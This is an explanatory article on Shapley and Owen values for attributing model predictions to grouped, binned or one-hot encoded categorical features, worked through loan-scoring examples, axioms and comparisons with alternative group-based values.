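# Owen Values and Shapley Values for Explaining Predictions from Grouped or Binned Categorical Features

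## How a prediction is divided among features

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who jointly produced it. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain individual predictions. They treat the model's input features as the players and its output as the total, and each feature receives a positive or negative number, or zero, called its attribution. The Owen value is a related rule that divides the total first among groups of players, then among the members of each group.

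Groups matter here because a single feature often occupies several columns of a data table. Marital status, for instance, is commonly encoded as one yes-or-no column per status. An analyst can treat either each column or each original feature as a player, and the two choices can lead to different attributions for the same prediction by the same model. The difference matters legally for some users. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes feature attribution as one way to find the factor that contributed most.

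### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of them. A subset S is called a coalition, and v(S) is its worth, the amount its members can get without the others. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which a law needs 51 votes to pass. One party holds 35 seats and five others hold 13 each. A coalition has worth 1 if it can pass a law and 0 otherwise.

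To divide the 1 among the parties, suppose they enter the chamber one at a time in a random order, and the credit goes to whichever party turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The large party does so only when it arrives third or fourth, because the coalition still loses if it joins earlier and has already won if it joins later. It therefore gets the credit in a third of all orders, and its Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 2/3 equally, at 2/15 each.

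If the five small parties merge, the new party has 65 seats and can pass laws alone, so it receives the whole value of 1. As separate parties, the five received a total of 2/3. The merger changes the division without moving any seats because the division depends on who counts as a player. In the same way, the division of a prediction depends on how the columns of a data table are grouped into players.

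### Turning a model into a game

A game needs a number for every coalition of features, including those that leave some features out, but a model needs a complete row of inputs to make a prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, in which features in the coalition keep the values observed for the person in question and some rule fills in the absent ones. This gives the value function v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in coalition S are known.

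For example, a model scores loan applicants on two features, prior default and age band. The score is 12 if the applicant has a prior default and is in age band b, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a prior default, the age bands a, b and c are equally likely, and the two features are independent. The prediction to explain is the score of 12 for an applicant who has a prior default and is in band b.

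The marginal game fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. Write f for the model, x for the applicant's row, X for a random row of the data, and R for the features outside S. Then

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where E stands for the average over the data. In practice an analyst takes a set of background data (the rows that supply values for absent features), overwrites the columns in S with the applicant's own values in every row, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs. Six background rows represent the example exactly, one for each combination of default status and band. With nothing overwritten, one row in six scores 12, so v is 2 for no features. Setting default to "yes" everywhere leaves two rows in six that score 12, and v is 4 for default alone. Setting the band to b everywhere leaves three, and v is 6 for age band alone. With both set, every row scores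 12.

The conditional game uses only rows that agree with the applicant on the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

For default alone, the analyst keeps the three rows with a prior default. One of them is in band b, so the average is again 4. The other coalitions match as well, because the two games agree when features are independent. They generally differ under dependence. If three quarters of the applicants in band b had a prior default while the overall rate stayed at one half, the marginal game would still give age band alone a worth of 6, since it pairs band b with the default rate of the whole population. The conditional game would give it 9, the average score of applicants in band b.

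The marginal and conditional games are often given other names. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal game interventional and the conditional game observational. "Interventional" can be misleading, because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the applicant, as Chen and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey. When features are correlated, which game to use depends on the purpose, but this choice does not arise in the example as long as default and age band are independent.

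A simpler value function replaces the values of absent features with those of one fixed reference row. If the reference is an applicant in band a with no prior default, the worths are 0, 0, 0 and 12, since neither feature alone raises the score, and the two features share the 12 equally. The choice of reference can also make the attribution depend on how the table codes a category. In an example from the same 2022 survey, a linear model includes gender as a 0/1 column and the reference row is all zeros. The person's gender receives an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 when the 0 and 1 are swapped, although the two models give identical predictions. A reference row of column averages removes the discrepancy in that linear model, but it compares people with someone who is half male and half female. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard the value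 function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and the two-feature applicant example supports their view.

### Averaging over joining orders

Once v is in place, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S: how much the worth rises when i joins. The first bracket is a weight. Players can join in n! orders. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them, exactly the members of S come before i, because those before i can line up in |S|! ways and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The formula is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all joining orders, each equally likely.

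With two players there are only two orders:

| Joining order | Default adds | Age band adds |
|---|---|---|
| Default, then age band | 4 − 2 = 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Age band, then default | 12 − 6 = 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 4 for default and 6 for age band. They sum to 10, which is the applicant's score of 12 minus the average score of 2. A high score requires both a prior default and band b, and the two play the same role in the model. Age band receives more because band b is rarer than a prior default, so learning that the applicant is in band b raises the expected score more.

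The amount a feature adds depends on its place in the order. Default adds 2 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, because a prior default raises the score only in combination with band b. Averaging over the orders removes the need to pick one. In a linear model with independent features, each feature adds the same amount in every order, namely its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Chen and colleagues use such a case in their 2020 paper, with coefficients 1, 2 and 3, means of zero and a row of ones, so the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3.

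These attributions are local, meaning that they apply to a single prediction. Suppose a second applicant also has a prior default but is in band a, with a score of 0. Then v is 2 for no features, 4 for default alone, 0 for age band alone, and 0 for both features together. Default receives 1 and age band receives −3, which sum to 0 − 2 = −2. Prior default therefore accounts for 1 point in this applicant's score, compared with 4 in the first applicant's.

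### Four axioms

The average over orders is a natural rule, but it is not the only conceivable one. The usual argument for it is axiomatic. Serrano lists four conditions:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the worth of the full set of players.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. (Serrano uses the older name, dummy player.)
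- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of the shares in those two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four. Game theorists usually set the worth of the empty coalition, v(∅), to zero, but for a model v(∅) is the average output before any feature is known. Efficiency therefore means that the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), here 12 − 2 = 10.

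The example shows why the axioms allow only one division. Relative to the average score of 2, default alone is worth 2, age band alone 4, and both together 10. This game is the sum of three simpler ones. In the first, default produces 2 and age band never adds anything, so efficiency and the null-player axiom give the whole 2 to default. In the second, age band produces 4 by itself and gets all of it for the same reason. In the third, the remaining 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 appears only when both features are present. Game theorists call this remainder the dividend of the pair. The two features are interchangeable in producing it, so symmetry gives 2 to each. By additivity, default gets 2 + 2 = 4 in total and age band gets 4 + 2 = 6. The same decomposition works for any number of players.

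Shapley originally listed three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom applied to any coalition T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, which means that players outside T add nothing to any coalition. The axiom required the members of T to share exactly v(T). If one player never adds anything, the full set of players and the set without that player both meet this condition. The two sets have the same worth, so the idle player receives zero. Modern texts state this result as a separate axiom.

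Additivity is the condition hardest to justify as fair. Serrano considers it a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. It is also unnecessary, since Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derives the same value from a monotonicity condition, without additivity or the null-player axiom. Under this condition, roughly, a player whose marginal contributions do not fall from one game to another should not receive less in the second.

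For model explanation, though, additivity has practical uses. The marginal game in the example is the average of six single-reference games, one per background row, so its Shapley values are the averages of theirs. Against the reference row with no default and band a, default and age band receive 6 each. Against the row with a prior default and band a, only the band differs, so it receives all 12. Averaging over the six rows gives 4 and 6 again. Additivity also helps with models that add up many decision trees. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues use the fact that, in the marginal game, a feature absent from a tree is a null player for that tree. An analyst can therefore compute the attributions tree by tree, considering only the features each tree uses, and add the results. This can save computation because the number of coalitions doubles with every additional player.

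### From Shapley to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley published *A value for n-person games* in 1953 to determine what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, which the theory of the time could not do for most games of interest. He adopted several assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. One was that players can transfer utility among themselves, which raises no difficulty for a model's score because the score is a single number. Another was that the function v represents the game adequately. That assumption is much harder to justify in machine learning, where an analyst has to construct v from the model and can do so in several ways.

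Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, discuss three earlier methods that use Shapley values to explain predictions. Shapley regression values require retraining the model on every subset of features and comparing the predictions with and without a given feature. Shapley sampling values, developed by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, avoid retraining by averaging the model's output over training-data values of the missing features. They also use only a sample of the differences between predictions, rather than computing them all. Quantitative Input Influence is a broader framework that includes a nearly identical sampling procedure.

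Lundberg and Lee showed that these three methods and three others share one form. Each explains a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature. In the running example, with v(∅) as the base value, the explanation is 12 = 2 + 4 + 6. They then proved that the Shapley value is the only method of this form that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy requires the base value and the features' numbers to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires an input that is absent from the original row to receive zero. Consistency, which is close to Young's condition, requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee named the resulting attributions SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

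The uniqueness result holds for a given game, and the 2017 paper involves two. It defines SHAP values through the conditional game, but conditional averages are hard to estimate, so it approximates them by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to computing the marginal game. The name SHAP has covered both games ever since, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which one produced a given value.

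### How tables store features

So far each feature has been one player. A data table may hold the same feature in quite different forms. A number such as income can stay as it is, in a single column. A category needs some translation, because many models accept only numbers. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, describes the main options in scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data*. Applied to the three age bands, the most common ones look like this:

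| Age band | Integer code | Indicator columns for a, b, c | Indicator columns for b, c only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| c | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

An integer code keeps the feature in one column but imposes an order and equal spacing on its levels, which may be meaningless for a category such as region. Indicator columns, also called dummy or one-hot columns, avoid this. Each column is 1 if the feature has a given level and 0 otherwise, and exactly one of them is 1.

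The full set of indicator columns is redundant, since any column can be computed from the others. In linear regression without a penalty on the coefficients, this redundancy leaves the coefficients without a unique solution. The usual remedy is to drop one column, so that a row of zeros represents its level, called the reference level. According to scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder* documentation, the encoder keeps all columns by default, and dropping one breaks the symmetry of the representation, which can bias later models such as penalized regressions. If the encoder is also set to ignore levels absent from the training data, it encodes them as rows of zeros too, making them indistinguishable from the reference level.

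Features with many levels, such as postal codes, would produce many indicator columns. One solution is to merge the rare levels. In scikit-learn's example, a column holds 20 cats, 10 rabbits, 5 dogs and 3 snakes, and a minimum frequency of 6 merges the dogs and snakes into a single "infrequent" level. Another solution is target encoding, which replaces each level with an average of the outcome the model is meant to predict. The encoder pulls each level's average towards the overall average, giving the level's own average a weight of n/(m + n), where n is the number of rows with that level and m is a smoothing factor. With 20 rows, m = 20, a level average of 0.5 and an overall average of 0.2, the code is 0.35. The feature then occupies one column, and the model cannot distinguish two levels that have the same code.

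Binning turns a number into a category by replacing it with the range it falls in. The ranges can have equal widths, hold equal numbers of rows, or follow clusters in the data. The analyst can also choose them, as in a scikit-learn example that cuts age at 1, 13, 20 and 60 to get infants, kids, teens, adults and senior citizens. Some methods replace the range with a representative value, which keeps the feature in a single column. scikit-learn's standard binning tool produces indicator columns by default, so one numeric feature can become five columns.

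The number of players can grow quickly this way. Another of the library's examples describes website visitors by gender, continent and browser, which have two, four and four possible levels. Stored as indicator columns, these three features fill ten columns. Treating each column as a player, instead of each feature, raises the number of coalitions from 8 to 1,024. Most of the additional coalitions correspond to odd states of knowledge, such as knowing nothing about a visitor's browser except that it is not Safari.

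## The Owen value: dividing first among groups, then within them

An analyst can keep every column as a player and still prevent the number of columns from affecting each feature's total by restricting the orders in which the columns can join. Guillermo Owen introduced this rule in a 1977 paper, *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*. A union is a group of players who act together, such as workers who negotiate as a body, and "a priori" means the groups exist before the division starts. Every player belongs to exactly one group, though a group may have a single member.

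### Orders that keep groups together

Suppose a lender's model uses three 0/1 columns: a missed rent payment (column 1), a missed card payment (column 2) and low income (column 3). The risk score is 12 if all three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The applicant has a 1 in every column and the reference row has all 0s, so v is 12 for the full set of columns and 0 for every smaller coalition. Game theorists call this a unanimity game, because a coalition has worth only if it includes every member of a certain set. Columns 1 and 2 both describe payment history, so the analyst groups them and leaves column 3 in a group of its own.

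Whichever column joins last raises the score from 0 to 12 and gets all the credit:

| Joining order | Columns 1 and 2 adjacent? | Column that adds 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | No | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | No | 1 |

The Shapley value averages over all six orders. Each column comes last in two of them, so each receives 4. The Owen value averages over only the four orders in which columns 1 and 2 join consecutively. Column 3 comes last in two of those four and receives 6, while columns 1 and 2 receive 3 each. The payment columns receive less than under the Shapley value because both of the excluded orders end with one of them. Wiese (2011), in *Unions and unemployment benefits*, describes the rule as players queuing outside a room and entering one at a time, with each group staying together.

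The general formula follows from counting these orders. Let m be the number of groups, G the group of player i, and g the number of players in G. Then

Ow_i = Σ_H Σ_S [ |H|! (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

Here H runs over all sets of groups other than G, Q contains all the players in the groups in H, and S runs over all subsets of G without i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the groups in H come before G. The second is the probability that, within G, exactly the members of S come before i. Both have the form of the Shapley weight, with groups as the players in the first and the members of G as the players in the second. The third bracket is what i adds on arrival.

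Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, write out the Owen value formula for three players with groups {1,2} and {3}. Player 1 can arrive first, after player 2 only, after player 3 only, or after both, and the Owen value weights its contribution in each case by 1/4. The Shapley weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/3 for arriving after both, and 1/6 for each of the other two cases. In the lending example, column 1 adds 12 when both other columns are present and nothing otherwise, so its Owen value is 12/4 = 3 and its Shapley value is 12/3 = 4.

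The formula includes coalitions that combine part of one group with other whole groups, but none that contain parts of two groups. If income also took up two columns, 3 and 4, the formula would leave out the coalitions {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}. The Shapley value depends on the worths of these coalitions, but the Owen value does not.

The Owen value equals the Shapley value when every group has one member or when all players form a single group. In both cases, no order can place an outsider between members of the same group, so all n! orders count. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) point out in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that Owen's multilinear extension, despite its name, is different from the Owen value. It rewrites the Shapley value as an integral to help compute it, and involves no groups.

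### Group totals and the quotient game

The quotient game treats each group as a single player. In the lending example, the players are payment history and income. The game's value is 12 only when both are present, so each has a Shapley value of 6, called the group Shapley value. In every game, the Owen values of a group's members sum to the group Shapley value, which is called the quotient game property. Here, the two payment columns have Owen values of 3 and 3, which sum to 6.

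The proof uses the joining orders that keep groups together. In each of these orders, the members of a group join one directly after another, so their contributions add up to the worth just after the last member joins minus the worth just before the first one does. The group would contribute the same amount if it joined as one player. Since every arrangement of the groups is equally likely, averaging this amount over the orders gives the group's Shapley value in the quotient game.

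The Shapley values of individual columns need not add up in this way. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, faced this problem with models that make predictions about networks changing over time. The inputs are events, such as a link between two nodes at a certain moment, and each event has several features. When they treated every feature of every event as a player, the Shapley values of an event's features did not generally sum to the event's own Shapley value. They used Owen values for the features instead, so that the feature values of each event sum to its Shapley value.

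The quotient game involves only complete groups, so group totals do not depend on how the analyst codes the information inside a group. Chen, Chen and Ye show why this matters with a logistic credit model whose output is σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The inputs are the number of payments overdue by less than three months, the number overdue by more than three months, and income. The person whose prediction is being explained has values 0, 40 and 20, and the reference row is all zeros. A second version of the table replaces the first column with the total number of overdue payments. The person's values become 40, 40 and 20, and the formula σ(−10 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃) gives the same outputs.

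In the original table, x₁ equals its reference value and contributes nothing, while either of the other columns alone raises the output from about 0 to about 1. Those two columns receive about 1/2 each, so the payment columns total 1/2. In the second table, any one of the three columns is enough to raise the output, so each receives about 1/3 and the payment columns total 2/3. The group Shapley value of payment history is 1/2 in both tables. Chen, Chen and Ye prove that the group Shapley value stays the same under any invertible recoding within a group, and so does the sum of the group's Owen values, by the quotient game property. The same property means that the Owen values of a categorical feature's indicator columns sum to the feature's Shapley value.

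The Owen value can also be computed in two steps, using a Shapley value to divide the credit inside a group. In the first step, the analyst takes each subset S of the group, removes the group's other members, and computes the Shapley value of S as a single player alongside the other complete groups. In the second step, this value becomes the worth of S in a new game among the group's members, and the Shapley values of that game are the Owen values. Sussek and Heindorf describe a player's Owen value as its contribution to the Shapley value of its group. For the payment columns, the internal worth of either column alone is 0, because the score stays at 0 without the other, and the worth of both together is 6, so each column receives 3.

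### Symmetry within groups and between them

Owen characterized the value by five axioms, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025) list in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*. Efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom are the same as for the Shapley value. The symmetry axiom is weaker because it applies only within a group, where two players who contribute the same to every coalition must receive equal shares. The fifth axiom requires groups that are interchangeable in the quotient game to receive equal totals. In the lending example, columns 1 and 3 contribute the same to every coalition but receive 3 and 6, which Shapley's symmetry axiom would rule out.

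As with the Shapley value, the axioms determine the Owen value because every game is a sum of unanimity games with positive or negative amounts. The two values differ only in how they divide the amount in each unanimity game. For the Owen value, symmetry between groups splits the amount equally among the groups that have an indispensable member, and symmetry within groups splits each group's share equally among its indispensable members.

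Other sets of axioms also lead to the Owen value. Anna Khmelnitskaya and Elena Yanovskaya replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with marginality, the condition that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receives the same amount in both. Their result parallels Young's characterization of the Shapley value.

He and colleagues instead weaken the requirement of equal treatment between groups. They require two groups to receive equal totals only if every player in one and every player in the other are mutually dependent, meaning that neither adds anything to a coalition without the other. Their example is an industry in which manufacturers need distributors to reach the market and distributors need the manufacturers' goods. This weaker axiom needs an additional one to determine the Owen value in all games. In the lending example, though, it already forces the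 6–6 split between payment history and income, because each payment column is mutually dependent with column 3, so rejecting that split means rejecting even the weaker axiom.

### The interactions behind the disagreement

Dividends show exactly when the Shapley and Owen values differ. The dividend of a coalition T is the part of its worth that no smaller coalition produces:

λ_T = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T| − |S|} v(S)

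For default and age band in the earlier example, this gives 12 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 4, the same remainder as before. In terms of dividends, the two values are

φ_i = Σ_T λ_T / |T|

Ow_i = Σ_T λ_T / ( m_T × |T ∩ G| )

where both sums run over the coalitions T that contain i, and m_T is the number of groups with at least one member in T. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of T. The Owen value splits it equally among the groups that T touches, then equally among T's members in each group.

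Adding up over the members of G gives the difference between the group totals:

Owen total − Shapley total = Σ_T λ_T × [ 1/m_T − |T ∩ G| / |T| ]

where the sum runs over the coalitions with a member in G. The bracket is zero if T lies inside one group, and also if T has the same number of members in every group it touches. Group totals can therefore differ only through coalitions that hold several members of one group together with outsiders, and only when the numbers are unequal. The same is true of the attributions of individual columns.

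Interactions between two columns therefore never make the Shapley and Owen values differ, because the two columns are either in the same group or in two different groups. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* mentions Explainable Boosting Machines, which add up trees that each depend on at most two features. In the marginal game of such a model, no coalition of three or more features has a nonzero dividend, so the Shapley and Owen values coincide for every partition of the features. This need not hold in the conditional game, where correlations among the features can create dividends for such coalitions even though the model has no interactions among three or more features.

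In the lending example, the only dividend is 12, which all three columns share. Payment history has two of the three columns, so the Shapley value gives it 8. It is one of two groups, so the Owen value gives it 6. Grouping lowers its total by 2 points because the dividend is positive. If the dividend were negative, grouping would raise its total.

An example from Wiese, scaled up to 12 points, has a negative dividend. An employer can produce 12 with either of two workers, and a second worker adds nothing. The Shapley values are 8 for the employer and 2 for each worker. If the workers form a union, the Owen values are 6 for the employer and 3 for each worker. Each pair of employer and worker has a dividend of 12, so the full set has a dividend of −12 to cancel the double counting. The workers' combined share of that −12 is −8 under the Shapley value but only −6 under the Owen value.

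A change in what a group can obtain by itself can reverse the effect of grouping on its members' values. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses an economic example by Stefan Krasa, Akram Temimi and Nicholas Yannelis in which players 1 and 2 bargain as a unit against player 3. With complete information, players 1 and 2 can together obtain 2.5 without player 3, and forming a unit raises the value of each from 39/32 to 40/32. If differences in what they know reduce that 2.5 to 2, while all other worths stay the same, forming a unit lowers the value of each from 109/96 to 108/96. The effect reverses because the dividend of all three players rises from −3/8 to 1/8.

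### Whether column 3 deserves the larger share

If the three columns were people, the union between players 1 and 2 could plausibly explain player 3's larger share. Wiese describes the members of a union as telling the others, "If you take some of us, you'll have all of us." Players 1 and 2 can then no longer withhold their cooperation separately, so player 3 faces a single partner. Each side needs the other equally, and they split the 12 in half.

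Players 1 and 2 would still have been better off alone, with 4 each instead of 3. The economist John Harsanyi observed that bargaining as a member of a group can leave a player worse off, which became known as the Harsanyi paradox. Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues attributed it to players giving up several "rights to talk" for one when they merge.

Vidal-Puga's bargaining procedure gives this right a precise meaning. First, a randomly chosen member of each group proposes a division, and the other members accept or reject it. Once every group has agreed on a proposal, the procedure selects one at random, and the other groups accept or reject it. After a rejection, the bargaining may start again, or the proposer may have to leave, along with the rest of the group if other groups rejected the proposal. Every group's proposal has the same chance of selection, whatever the group's size, so a player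 in a large group has less chance of making the decisive proposal than a player who stays alone. In a broad class of games, the expected payoffs are the Owen values.

Vidal-Puga considers the Owen value a good measure of players' expectations when the groups are outside their control, as with the member states of a federated country. Hart and Kurz (1983) used it in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* to study how groups form and which are stable, assuming that players join forces to strengthen their bargaining position.

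Columns cannot bargain, so an explanation of a prediction needs a different reason for giving column 3, low income, half of the total. The best reason is that its share should not depend on how many columns the lender uses to code payment history. The lender could replace columns 1 and 2 with a single column that is 1 when the applicant has missed both payments. The scores would stay the same, but the Shapley value would give 6 to each of the two remaining columns. If the lender instead spread payment history over ten columns, all of which must be 1 for a score of 12, the Shapley value of low income would fall to 12/11, or about 1.1. With all the payment columns in one group, the Owen value of low income is 6 in every case.

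This argument assumes that payment history is one thing to compare with income. If a missed rent payment and a missed card payment are separate facts that should each be compared with income, a share of 4 for each column better describes their equal roles. We cannot tell from the model's scores which view is right. If the analyst grouped columns 2 and 3 instead, column 1 would receive the 6, so the analyst needs to justify the choice of partition separately.

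For the same reason, treating the Owen value as an approximate Shapley value can be misleading. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) applies Owen's rule to nested groups of image pixels, describes the result as an approximation of Shapley values, and also calls it simply "the Shapley values". A substitute is understandable, because computing the full Shapley value for an image would take far too long. But in the lending example, 4 and 6 are both exact, and more computation would not bring them closer together while the groups stay the same.

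### Other values for games with groups

Owen's rule is one of several that extend the Shapley value to games with groups. A second version of the lender's model helps distinguish these rules. Its score is 12 whenever columns 1 and 3 are both 1, and column 2 has no effect. The groups are still {1,2} and {3}.

| Rule | Attributions if the score needs columns 1, 2 and 3 | Attributions if the score needs only columns 1 and 3 |
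|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 0, 6 |
| Owen value | 3, 3, 6 | 6, 0, 6 |
| Aumann–Drèze value | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two-step Shapley value | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Vidal-Puga's size-weighted value | 4, 4, 4 | 7, 1, 4 |
| Collective value | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

The Aumann–Drèze value, from a 1974 paper by Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze, computes the Shapley value inside each group as if the other groups did not exist. Wiese uses it to model separate firms, each dividing only what it produces. In both versions of the lending model, neither group produces anything alone, so every column receives 0 and the score of 12 remains unexplained. The rule is unsuitable for explaining a prediction whenever features in different groups interact.

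Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, proposes a rule that does divide the full amount. Despite its name, it differs from the two-step form of the Owen value. Each player first receives a Shapley value computed inside the group, as in the Aumann–Drèze value. The group then takes its group Shapley value, subtracts what it can produce alone, and divides the remainder equally among its members:

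TSh_i = φ_i(G) + [ φ_G − v(G) ] / g

where φ_i(G) is the player's Shapley value in the game restricted to G, and φ_G is the group Shapley value.

This rule always gives the same group totals as the Owen value, so an analyst who reports only totals can use either. Within groups, the two can differ widely. In the second lending model, the payment group receives 6 and produces nothing alone, so columns 1 and 2 get 3 each under this rule, although the model ignores column 2. The Owen value gives column 2 nothing because its internal game includes what column 1 can produce together with column 3.

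Kamijo intended this generosity because the rule reflects mutual aid, in which group members share gains even with someone who contributed nothing. The rule also guarantees equal shares to members who contribute equally when their group is considered alone, which the Owen value does not. These aims are reasonable for a mutual-assistance society, but an explanation that credits a column the model never uses is wrong about the model. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* also notes that removing players who contribute nothing can change the two-step Shapley values of the remaining players, so an analyst who explains a model tree by tree cannot just leave out the features that a tree does not use.

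The last two rules in the table address the complaint that the Owen value ignores group size. Vidal-Puga changes the bargaining procedure so that a group's chance of having its proposal selected is proportional to its size. A group of two then receives twice as much as a single player when both are indispensable, which restores the 4, 4, 4 division in the first model. In the 2012 version of the paper, Vidal-Puga reports that the Harsanyi paradox disappears under this rule for convex games, in which a player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Kamijo's collective value, introduced in *A collective value* (2007), also weights groups by size but keeps the equal division of the surplus within each group.

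Both rules give the payment group 8 points in the second model, even though column 2 has no effect on the score. A lender could therefore raise payment history's attribution and lower income's by adding irrelevant columns to the payment group. Vidal-Puga defends the rule by arguing that players who contribute nothing may still have bargaining power, but this argument does not apply to columns. Of the six rules in the table, only the Shapley and Owen values account for the whole prediction and also give nothing to a column that never changes it.

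## Categorical features split into indicator columns

Explanations of models that use indicator columns often list each column separately. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, shows the ten largest SHAP values for one record in a flood-insurance dataset, including −0.0407 for "basement 0", 0.0183 for "basement 3", 0.0227 for "damage_cause 4" and 0.0174 for "damage_cause 1". A record has only one damage cause, so at least one of the two damage_cause values is for a cause that did not apply. The paper notes that such explanations can be hard for non-technical users to interpret.

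Adding up the Shapley values of a feature's columns generally does not give the Shapley value of the feature. For example, the two damage-cause entries sum to 0.0401, ahead of building age at 0.0272, but this sum may differ from the value damage cause would have as a single feature. Splitting one feature into columns also changes the values of the other features, including those that still have a single column.

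### The age band as two columns

In the running example, the applicant has a prior default, is in age band b and has a score of 12. With the two features as players, default receives 4 and age band receives 6. Suppose the lender stores the age band in indicator columns for b and c, with band a as the reference level. The applicant's row becomes default = 1, b = 1, c = 0. The model, a decision tree called tree 1, gives a score of 12 if default = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and 0 otherwise. Every applicant's score is the same as before.

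With three columns as players, the marginal game has eight worths:

| Known columns | Worth |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| default | 4 |
| b | 4 |
| c | 2 |
| default and b | 8 |
| default and c | 4 |
| b and c | 6 |
| All three | 12 |

To find the worth of column b alone, the analyst overwrites b with 1 in all six background rows. Two of those rows come from band c and still have c = 1, so tree 1 gives them 0. Two of the other four have a prior default and score 12, so the average is 4. The age band as a whole feature had a worth of 6, which the columns reach only when both are known.

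| Player | Shapley value | Owen value with b and c grouped |
|---|---|---|
| default | 3.67 | 4 |
| b | 4.67 | 4.5 |
| c | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| b and c together | 6.33 | 6 |

The Shapley values of the age columns sum to 6.33 instead of 6, and default receives 3.67 instead of 4, although nothing about default has changed. The attributions must still sum to 10, so any excess for the age band lowers the combined attribution of the other features.

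The Owen value uses only the four orders in which b and c join one directly after the other. Column b adds 2, 4, 4 and 8 in these orders, an average of 4.5, and column c adds 2, 0, 4 and 0, an average of 1.5. Default adds 2 when it joins first and 6 when it joins last, an average of 4. Default therefore gets 4 and the two columns together get 6, the same totals as when age band was a single player.

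### Where the extra third of a point comes from

Shapley values are additive, so the analyst can compare the applicant with one background row at a time and average the results. In each comparison, a column is a null player if the applicant and the background row have the same value in it. Tree 1 gives 12 only when all three columns have the applicant's values, so the 12 is divided equally among the columns that differ.

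| Background row | Columns that differ | Shares of default, b, c | Shares of default, age band |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default, band a | default, b | 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6 |
| No default, band b | default | 12, 0, 0 | 12, 0 |
| No default, band c | default, b, c | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Default, band a | b | 0, 12, 0 | 0, 12 |
| Default, band b | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Default, band c | b, c | 0, 6, 6 | 0, 12 |
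| Average | | 3.67, 4.67, 1.67 | 4, 6 |

The whole discrepancy comes from the row with no default and band c. The person in that row differs from the applicant in two features but three columns, so the age columns get 8 of the 12 points instead of 6. The 2 extra points average out to a third of a point over the six rows. Equivalently, the three columns have a joint dividend of 2, and the Shapley value gives the age columns two thirds of it, while the Owen value gives them half.

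The size of the discrepancy depends on the encoding. If the lender kept a third indicator column for band a and the tree also required a = 0, the row with no default and band a would differ from the applicant in three columns too. The sum for age would rise to 6.67 and the value for default would fall to 3.33. Keeping or dropping the column would therefore change the explanation but not anyone's score.

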